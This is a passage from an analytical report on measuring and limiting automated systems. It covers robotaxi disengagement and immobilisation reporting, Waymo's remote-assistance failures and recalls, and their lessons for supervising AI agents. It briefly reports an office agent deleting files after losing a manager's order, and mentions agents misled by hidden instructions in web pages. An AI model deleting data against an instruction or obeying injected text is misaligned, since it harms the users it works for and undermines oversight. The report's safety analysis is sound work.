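Company B's published score is more than twice as good as A's. Suppose A also tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, which adds 59 precautionary takeovers. A now has 100 disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles. B tells its drivers to wait and see whether the car copes, and has two crashes as a result. B's score is now more than five times as good as A's. A company could rise in the rankings by testing on easy roads and by making its drivers slower to intervene, and the second is dangerous.

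The figures also gave little information about cars with no driver to take over. Test cars covered 4,498,066 miles in California in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and 12% of those miles were driverless. A year later the total was over 9 million miles, and nearly half were driverless. A company with a deployment permit could charge passengers for rides, and it did not have to report disengagements in that commercial service. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles for 2025, but the State Assembly puts its total driving in California at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The reports therefore covered the cautious early stage of the technology in some detail but left out most of the driving that the public encountered.

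### What California requires now

In April 2026 the California DMV abolished the disengagement report. It accepted companies' argument that test drivers often take over for routine reasons unrelated to safety. It replaced the single count with several narrower ones for test fleets, set out in its *Order to Adopt*.

When a test driver takes over because of a system failure, the company must report it. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably, including cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited". The company must report these failures even if a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine without the takeover.

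This removes many trivial events, but it may also remove some of the edge cases that engineers most need to learn from. In the May 2026 crash, in which a Waymo car drove off after losing sight of a police officer, no component seems to have broken. If a test driver had been on board and braked in time, the company would have had to decide whether misunderstanding the officer was a malfunction. The form lists "actions of other road users" and construction among the possible causes, which suggests a broad reading, but a company with a narrower reading could leave such cases out.

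Test fleets must also report hard braking. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Sudden braking matters because other drivers often run into the back of self-driving cars. The DMV restricted the count to faster roads and stronger braking after companies complained that it would otherwise include harmless, sensible manoeuvres. These limits reduce the old problem of penalising caution but don't remove it, since a car that correctly brakes hard to avoid a child still adds to the total.

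The larger change is that companies must now report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Previously the DMV learned of these only from the news and social media, although they had become common. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

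Even so, the new count might have missed much of that evening. The State Assembly notes that the Waymo cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot. Read literally, the definition excludes a car that blocks a street for 20 minutes and then drives away by itself. The form also has a question about whether several of a company's cars became stuck within 50 metres of one another. That question would not identify a city-wide failure that left one car at each of a hundred intersections, so an analyst would have to find it from the times and coordinates.

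For commercial fleets, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* requires crash reports and quarterly reports of immobilisations and miles driven. System-failure reports apply only when a person in the car took over, so a driverless taxi should have none to file. The quarterly reports make it possible to calculate immobilisations per mile, whereas the disengagement reports never provided such a rate for robotaxis in service. Outsiders may see less of this data, because companies may ask the DMV to keep commercially sensitive details confidential.

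Police officers can now also send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law. The notice carries no set penalty, and the count depends on an officer being there to see the car. The law firm Covington's guide *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new reports overlap with federal ones and do not change the state utilities commission's separate rules for robotaxis.

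### What the federal order leaves out

The federal reports come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. California now requires the same reports and will continue to if NHTSA withdraws its order. The State Assembly counted 927 crashes reported in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

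The order covers crashes, so it leaves out near misses and cars that block a fire engine without touching it. It also doesn't collect mileage, so the IIHS study had to get its mileage from Waymo. Most of the reported crashes happened in California, Arizona and Texas, but that mostly reflects where the cars drive.

### What to count for an agent

Software can record when people step in on an agent's work by interrupting it, refusing an action it asks permission to take, answering its questions, undoing what it has done, or finishing the task themselves.

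An interruption is the closest match to a test driver grabbing the wheel, and it is ambiguous in the same way, because people interrupt an agent to correct it but also because it is slow or they have thought of something else. A question from the agent resembles a car disengaging on its own, except that asking is often the right thing to do. An undone action is better evidence of a mistake, but counting undone actions misses mistakes that nobody can undo, such as an email sent to the wrong client.

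A refused approval has no real counterpart in a self-driving car, because drivers don't authorise each turn. Refusals are useful to record because they identify the exact action a person objected to, before any harm. But they depend on the person reading the request. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A user who reads every request refuses all ten, a refusal rate of 1%. Another user, who has found that the agent is nearly always right, reads one request in ten and approves the rest by habit. That user will refuse about one harmful action and approve the other nine, a refusal rate of about 0.1%. Judged by refusal rate, the agent appears ten times safer with the second user, even though that user is in more danger from it.

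Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, gives some idea of how people's supervision of Claude Code changes. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. According to a summary of the study, users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. That share rose with experience and, according to Anthropic, passed 40% among experienced users.

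Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Both groups used the same agent, so the difference more likely comes from how they supervised it than from its faults. New users seem to check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see something wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A ranking that counted those questions as interventions would reward developers for training agents to guess instead of ask.

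*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, reports that the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Inattention is therefore a much less likely explanation for the drop in interventions, because people who had stopped paying attention would probably not have got better results. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

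But a session, like a step, has no fixed size. If the average session had shrunk from 200 steps to 100, interventions would have risen from 2.7 to 3.3 per 100 steps while falling per session. The longest runs grew, which suggests that sessions did not shrink this way, although it is weak evidence about ordinary sessions. The success rate also covers only tasks whose outcome someone could judge. A harmful side effect that the user never noticed would change neither the success rate nor the intervention count.

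OpenAI's figures from September 2026 are per task. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

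The length of the tasks matters to what this says about the agents. Suppose that interventions arrive at a steady rate and that half of all six-hour tasks need at least one. By the formula for a fleet meeting a rare event, the rate is

ln(2) / 6 ≈ 0.12 per hour

or about one intervention every 8.7 hours. The same agent would need help on only 11% of one-hour tasks, and on 94% of tasks lasting a full day. A developer could therefore improve the headline figure simply by handing out shorter tasks, just as Company B improved its score with suburban miles.

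Counting only successful tasks leaves out the ones that failed, with or without help. It also treats answering one question the same as rescuing the whole project. Judging how close the agents were to working alone would require counting the two kinds of help separately.

OpenAI has also reported a measure of exposure, 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. If OpenAI counted interventions and harmful actions over the same agent workdays, it could publish a rate. It would still need to say what kind of work the agents did, since 100 hours of reformatting tables and 100 hours of changing a live database carry different risks.

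None of these counts works without a supervisor. When a user approves everything in advance and goes home, interruptions and refusals fall to zero however the agent behaves, as disengagements did when robotaxis began carrying paying passengers. A better measure for unattended work, based on California's immobilisation reports, might be the number of tasks that an agent leaves for somebody else to repair. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database, with half the records in each place, blocks other people's work much as a stalled robotaxi blocks traffic. The count would also need to include blockages that the agent eventually cleared by itself.

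### Reporting agent incidents

Explaining harm that has been noticed requires a different kind of record. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue that existing incident reports rely too heavily on public information to explain why an agent caused harm. They divide causes into the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as a web page with hidden instructions; and its reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. Investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools to tell these causes apart, so the paper recommends that companies keep this material and provide it on request.

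California requires a self-driving car to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a crash, and the company must keep that data for three years. For the office agent that deleted files after losing the manager's order, the equivalent record would have to include both the original messages and the condensed version of the conversation, since the order's absence from the condensed version explains the deletion. Thirty seconds of the agent's log could easily miss the order, which may have come hours before.

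Current law focuses on much larger harms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. In the European Union, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU also has a reporting duty for systems it classes as high-risk, but that duty is tied to requirements it has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

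If an agent deleted one office's accounts, the loss would fall below most of these thresholds. A developer could therefore comply fully while the same deletion happened every two and a half days across its customers. Reporting every small loss would overwhelm the authorities, but reporting a periodic total by type of failure would not. NHTSA already receives much of its crash data in a standard format that suits this kind of analysis.

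None of these laws requires a company to report how many tasks or steps its agents completed. If reported incidents doubled in a year, a regulator could not tell from the reports whether agents had become more dangerous, had done twice as much work, or had users who were quicker to complain. Developers could supply at least part of this data. For a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, so counting sessions is feasible. Steps would be a more useful unit if developers agreed on what counts as one. Developers could also report irreversible actions separately.

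## Can a system be kept to conditions it can handle, and who takes over when it is not?

A company can prevent some failures by keeping its system out of conditions it handles badly. For driverless cars, the operational design domain sets these limits by stating the conditions in which a car should work. The limits are useful only if the car can detect when it has reached one and then respond safely.

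### What the limits look like on paper

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) excludes very little. It covers every type of road a taxi could use, including freeways and car parks, at every speed limit and every hour of the day. It allows driverless operation in all rain and fog, and rules it out only when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The other main limit is the mapped service area.

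Waymo calls its day-to-day limits dynamic operating parameters. It may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. It doesn't have to list these restrictions in the statement, so outsiders can read where Waymo has permission to drive but not where it has decided to drive on a given day. For example, a road under several inches of water seems to fall inside the written domain, but Waymo tightened its weather limits after a car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio in April 2026.

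### Recognising the edge

Some limits are easy to check. A car can compare its position with a map, and the company can follow weather reports and keep its cars parked in bad conditions. When a limit approaches gradually, a car can do less instead of stopping, as Waymo's cars tend to do when they slow down in thickening fog. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the car attempts before its normal driving becomes unsafe. The abilities a car needs also depend on the fault. A car with one failed camera could perhaps crawl to a side street, whereas one that can no longer determine its position needs just enough control to stop.

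Limits that depend on the situation are much harder to enforce. In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Waymo's written domain included that type of road, and a check of road type, speed limit and map would have found nothing wrong. To stay out, a car has to recognise the closure, which is what it has trouble doing. If its perception software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, a monitor that relies on the same software will make the same mistake.

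### Widening the domain, and narrowing it again

Regulators let companies widen their domains in steps. In April 2025, the California DMV (2025) proposed requiring most manufacturers to test for at least 50,000 autonomous miles throughout the intended domain before applying to deploy. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a particular failure would show only that it happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. Such testing can show that a car copes with ordinary driving in a new place, but it provides little evidence about rare events there.

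Waymo's latest expansion needed two approvals. The DMV approved a larger area of California in November 2025. In January 2026, Waymo submitted an updated passenger safety plan covering the larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved the plan that August (CPUC, 2026). According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo begins in new cities with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

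CPUC had also asked whether a company should have to submit a fresh attestation whenever it changes its domain in a way that affects passenger safety, and gave freeways as an example. The existing attestation makes sure that a new fleet gets experience on California's roads before it carries passengers. Waymo (2026) replied that this purpose doesn't apply to a company already operating there. Waymo has a point, since much of what a car learns in one district is useful in the next, but freeways also present situations rare on city streets, such as lane closures at high speed and the rolling roadblock that Hogan described.

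Waymo tested on California's freeways for years before it began offering public rides on them in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred it from freeways because of the Burlingame closure and an incident on Highway 280 involving highway patrol vehicles, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo can still test there with a specialist in the car, but it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can carry passengers there again. Years of testing with a driver aboard and a year of public service had not established whether freeways belonged in the domain, so a regulator that widens a domain in steps also needs the power to reverse a step quickly.

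### When stopping is dangerous

When a car leaves its domain or suffers a serious fault, it falls back to a minimal risk condition. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The movement that gets the car there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

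Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the names are too strong. A car that brakes without examining its surroundings may stop without having minimised any risk on the way. In earlier work, several of these researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times. Pulling over can be worse than staying put, as the Cruise crash showed, and a car that stops correctly in its lane can still block an ambulance.

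Brettin and colleagues describe a danger in using remote help to take a car outside its domain. A car reaches a construction site that it can't drive through alone, so a remote operator guides it. Halfway through, the connection fails and the operator loses control of the car. The car's own software wasn't designed for these conditions, so nobody has established what it will do. It might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

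They consider it almost impossible to make a radio link reliable enough, so they propose that a car accept remote guidance only where a system built for the purpose can still stop it acceptably without that guidance. Safety would then depend less on the quality of the network and more on the abilities of the car, which its makers can test. The drawback is that remote help could no longer take cars through every place where they get stuck.

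### The four conditions for remote assistance

Remote staff can give a driverless car information or advice, which is called remote assistance, or steer and brake it themselves, which is called remote driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a remote assistance service in which helpers answer the car's requests and do not continuously watch any vehicle. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report is based on letters to seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their helpers step in.

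Koopman argues that this arrangement is safe only if the car asks for help when it needs it and the helper understands the scene, has enough time and control to fix the problem, and makes the right decision.

Even a good helper is no use if the car doesn't request help when it needs it. Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in the cases its training missed. In San Antonio the car's software recognised the water and slowed, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), but the car still drove in. The software also needed to treat the water as a reason to stop or request help.

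To understand a scene, a helper may need to know what happened earlier. If a person is lying on the ground, the helper needs to know whether the car hit them or they tripped, and a live camera feed may not show that. The helper may also need to know about other cars. When many robotaxis stalled in San Francisco in December 2025, some of them blocked others. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, observed that clearing such a jam could mean releasing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if helpers handle each car separately.

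Remote assistance can help a car that has already stopped, but it can't prevent a collision two seconds away. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a child near a school, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, a remote helper called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. A car at 17 mph covers about 25 feet a second, and Koopman thinks a helper may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene.

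### A wrong answer at a school bus

A helper can make a mistake even when the car is stopped and there is time to think. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of such a case in Austin, Texas.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

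The Waymo car sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the helper replied, "No." The Waymo car set off and drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the helper gave that answer. Senator Markey's office raised the possibility that the helper had no US driver's licence or was working from outdated pictures. Neither seems likely to be the whole explanation. Half of Waymo's helpers work abroad and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical delay on its US connections is about 150 milliseconds, which could hardly matter when the bus was stopped with its signs out.

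All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed it. Rejecting bad advice is hard in principle because a car asks for help when it is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that asks for the colour of a traffic light. A car could still apply stricter rules to some answers than to others. A wrong "yes" about the bus would have caused a short delay, while the wrong "no" sent a car past children. Waymo could, for example, require two helpers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. This would double the staff time for those questions, and would help only if the second helper could see clearly enough to catch the first one's mistake.

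### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a helper a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its January filing with the CPUC, the company counted 829 cars that drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

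By Waymo's account, its cars detected dark signals from about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. But the city's records show that firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it so that more crews could get through. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and cars began to wait at intersections for answers.

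*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the CPUC on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, describes what followed. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent out an ambulance, and a stalled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked Grant Avenue when a fire crew needed to use it. At 5:32 the city had messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold at 5:53.

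Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots, but the streets didn't clear immediately. Most of the reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff think they undercounted because they were busy with the emergency.

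Over 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops of two minutes or more ended when the car drove on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city documented at least four.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, so cars may have lost contact with their helpers. Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests. Most of the cars eventually drove on by themselves, which fits either explanation. Only Waymo has the records that would settle the question.

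A simple model shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars share 40 helpers, who take 30 seconds over each question. If each car asks once an hour, about seven helpers are busy at any moment and hardly any car waits. In a blackout, each car might need an answer after every five minutes of driving. The 40 helpers can answer 80 questions a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer every ten minutes, driving for five and standing still for five. With 1,600 cars and the same staff, each would stand still for 15 minutes after every five minutes of driving.

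Waymo's totals suggest that the surge was short and sharp. Even if all 7,000 crossings had each needed a minute of a helper's time, the work would have taken about 117 hours, enough to keep 11 people busy from noon to 11 p.m. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide. Either the requests came almost all at once, or each took much longer than a minute, or few helpers were free to answer them. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would have more capacity.

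Waymo introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment, when it was a sensible precaution, and says it worked in smaller outages. It became a hazard only when hundreds of cars requested confirmation at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the load without more staff, but it also means fewer human checks in the conditions they were introduced for, so the cars have to handle dark signals well enough on their own.

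San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and exercises to test them. The city had some warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without an effective response. The company acted only after a text from the mayor. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, called for regulation of how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Koopman adds that companies need enough helpers for a surge and should plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before one happens. But staffing for the worst hour is expensive, because most of those people would have little to do on an ordinary day.

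### Whether an agent can have a domain

An AI agent's domain can look too open-ended to write down. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that a chess program can only play chess, whereas a language-model agent's tasks depend on the software tools attached to it.

Roads are open-ended too, as Koopman's stop sign for jet fighters shows. Cars and agents differ more clearly in the actions they can take. A car can steer, speed up and slow down, and it can usually stop when the situation is unclear. An agent with a terminal can do nearly anything the account's owner could do by typing. Its possible mistakes are therefore as varied as its tools, and no single action is equivalent to braking.

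But developers choose which tools an agent gets. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which may control a whole computer, from domain-specific ones, such as an airline's customer-service agent that can only look up tickets and issue refunds. The airline's agent can do less than a car can. Customers may still write anything to it, and it may refund the wrong person, but it cannot delete the airline's files. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that designers can choose how independently an agent works separately from how capable it is and where it operates. Only some deployments of agents therefore have an open-ended domain.

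In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general. She argues that assessors need to know the conditions of use before they can identify the hazards. She calls evaluating risk "intractable" for a model that people might use for anything, because there are too many applications to examine.

Khlaaf also separates what a system is meant to do from what it must not do to others. In her driving example, the car is required to reach the correct lane for a turn, but a safety rule forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a stated limit. For the office agent, the requirement might be to clear duplicate files, and the safety rule might be not to remove anything a colleague has opened in the past month. A program can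 check that rule whatever the agent's reasons for deleting a file, and nobody has to list every situation in which a deletion would be wrong.

The most detailed proposal comes from Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They argue that different dangers become visible at different times, so no single safety filter can catch them all. One check compares the plan with the user's wishes and the organisation's policies before the agent acts. Another looks at the current state of the world and decides whether the agent may act at all, and how freely. A third monitors the action as it happens. The middle check contains the operational design domain, which covers the physical setting, what the system can perceive, the time and context, the permissions in force and the social norms. Within the domain, the agent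 gets an "autonomy envelope":

envelope = (L, Π, H)

where L is its level of autonomy, Π the tools and actions it may use, and H the longest it may run before a checkpoint. All three can change with the situation. The office agent might run for 50 steps at a time and move files freely during the day, but at night it might only read them. If the situation falls outside the domain, the software restricts the plan or hands over to a person.

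This design could have prevented the deletion of the accounts. The software would turn the manager's order into a ban on deleting anything in the shared drive and store it outside the conversation, so the ban would survive when other software condensed the messages. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that automatically turning informal wishes into checkable rules remains an open problem. Their example is a care robot that visits patients' rooms, and that physical setting is easier to describe than an office's unwritten customs.

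By their arithmetic, if each of the three checks works with a known probability, the chance that all three work is at least the sum of those probabilities minus 2. If each works 99.9% of the time, all three work at least 99.7% of the time, which allows up to 3 failures per 1,000 tasks. A fleet that completes 100,000 tasks a day could then average up to 300 failures daily. To guarantee an average of no more than one a day, each check could fail at most about once in 300,000 tasks. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 900,000 trials of each check without a failure. Limiting the system to a domain reduces what testers have to cover, but they still have to measure rare failures.

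### What the limits cost

Giving an agent only a short list of tools is the simplest limit and probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. But it also prevents useful work. The airline's agent can refund a stranded passenger but can't find them a hotel, and adding a web browser to fix this would give it access to most of the internet. A tool can also allow more than its name suggests. An email tool that can write only to colleagues limits the agent much more than one that can write to anybody.

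A sandbox lets an agent use powerful tools on copies, but somebody then has to move the results into the real system. The check at that point matters most. The copy also goes out of date while the agent works. If an agent spends a day reorganising a copy of the customer database, staff will have changed the original by then.

Approvals let a person check actions before they happen, and *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) recommends specifying this step in advance as part of the agent's working environment. If a user takes ten seconds to approve each step of a 200-step task, approval takes 33 minutes, which may be longer than doing the job by hand. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions in its own traffic were irreversible. At that rate, asking only about irreversible actions would reduce the 200 approvals to one or two. This safeguard would then depend on how well software recognises irreversible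 actions. People may also read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

Spending limits cap losses from purchases, but they don't prevent harms that involve no spending, such as a deleted folder. They also work poorly against shared faults if a company sets them for each instance. With a limit of $50 per instance, a fault that makes 10,000 instances buy the wrong item could still cost $500,000. A limit for the whole fleet would stop this sooner, but it would also halt the instances that are working properly.

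Staged release limits how many people a new version can harm while its developer learns how it behaves. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends authorising each deployment separately, and compares this to hiring an employee whose responsibilities grow with trust. It also notes that agents lack an employee's legal status, moral responsibility and concern for reputation.

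A larger stage reveals more faults. Suppose the fleet of 10,000 instances starts with 1% of them, which together take 200,000 steps a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 steps would appear about twice a day, and the developer could fix it before it appeared 200 times a day across the full fleet. The deletion that occurs once in 50 million steps would appear about once in 250 days, so a developer wanting a 95% chance of seeing it would have to hold the release at 1% for about two years. No company is likely to do that, so the rarest failures will reach the full fleet, where something else, such as the list of tools, has to limit them.

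### Pausing in the middle of a task

For high-stakes work, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises that an agent should ask for clarification or abstain rather than make a confident mistake. This is usually right, and in one way it is easier for agents than for cars, because an agent can wait overnight for an answer without blocking a street.

But some tasks are harmful to leave unfinished. An agent might take a shop's website offline to update the prices, find a price it doesn't understand, and wait for an owner who is asleep while customers find the shop closed. Or it might cancel a traveller's old flight, stop to ask about the new one, and lose the last seat while it waits for an answer. In both cases it was reasonable to ask, but the agent should have done so before taking the site offline or cancelling the flight.

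The rule that Brettin and colleagues propose for cars would help here. An agent should begin a stretch of work only if it can stop at any point without outside help and without leaving damage. It could prepare the new prices on a copy and switch over in one step, or hold the new seat before cancelling the old one. Database software already offers transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Where the work can't be arranged this way, the agent can ask its questions before it starts, or start only while a person is available. Checkpoints such as H in Bensalem's envelope would also have to come at safe stopping points, since a checkpoint after exactly 50 steps could leave the website offline.

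An agent can also fall back by degrees, as a car does when it slows down in fog. It might lose permission to change anything but keep reading and drafting. This preserves most of its usefulness when only one action is in doubt, and it is safer than a complete stop when someone needs a record of what is unfinished.

### When every instance asks at once

Many agents ask their own users for help, which spreads the load better than a robotaxi company's central staff can. If 10,000 users each receive one question, nobody has a backlog. A company that runs agents on its customers' behalf doesn't have this advantage. Suppose its agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, 2% of them need help from staff, and each request takes three minutes. That is 100 hours of work a day, which would take 13 people working eight-hour shifts.

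Then a supplier redesigns the login page that all the agents use, and 10,000 instances get stuck within minutes. Answering their questions would take 500 hours, or nearly five working days for the same 13 people. Khlaaf's distinction between hardware and software explains why this is realistic. Hardware parts fail at random, at measurable rates, so failures of separate parts mostly happen one at a time. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. A company that bases its staffing on an average day assumes that requests arrive independently, but a shared fault causes many agents to ask for help at once.

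If software groups such questions by cause, one person can explain the new login page once and send the answer to every instance, much as Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out. This shortens the queue from days to minutes, but a mistake like the one in Austin would then reach all 10,000 instances. The company could first send the answer to 20 instances and check what they do with it before releasing it to the rest.

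## Why do some failures return after they have been fixed?

A remote helper can get a stuck car moving again, but the fault that stopped it remains until engineers change the software. That change should then fix the fault in every car in the fleet. But in 2025 and 2026, Waymo filed recalls over school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, and similar failures recurred within months of each repair or restriction. Press accounts disagree on some of the dates, so the reports Waymo had to file with NHTSA are the best source.

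### School buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars passed stopped school buses. The cars stopped for a bus, or began to, and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That design did not cause this problem until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the way.

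Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo sent out a correction between November 5 and 17, outside its usual release schedule, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

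But this was probably not the only way Waymo's cars were passing school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reported six cases dating back to May, months before the release that Waymo blamed. Video of the six cases shows a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line at least three times, which suggests some cars drove around the bus.

In Austin, the school district counted 19 cases from the start of the school year and asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo told KSAT that its update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). According to Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, the company declined to pause, and the district recorded at least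 one more violation after the update. The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED article about such an attempt, with a headline ending "It Didn't Work".

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether a Waymo recall remedy was adequate. *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in the Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, gives the number of vehicles as 2,895. NHTSA said that most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy was in place. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

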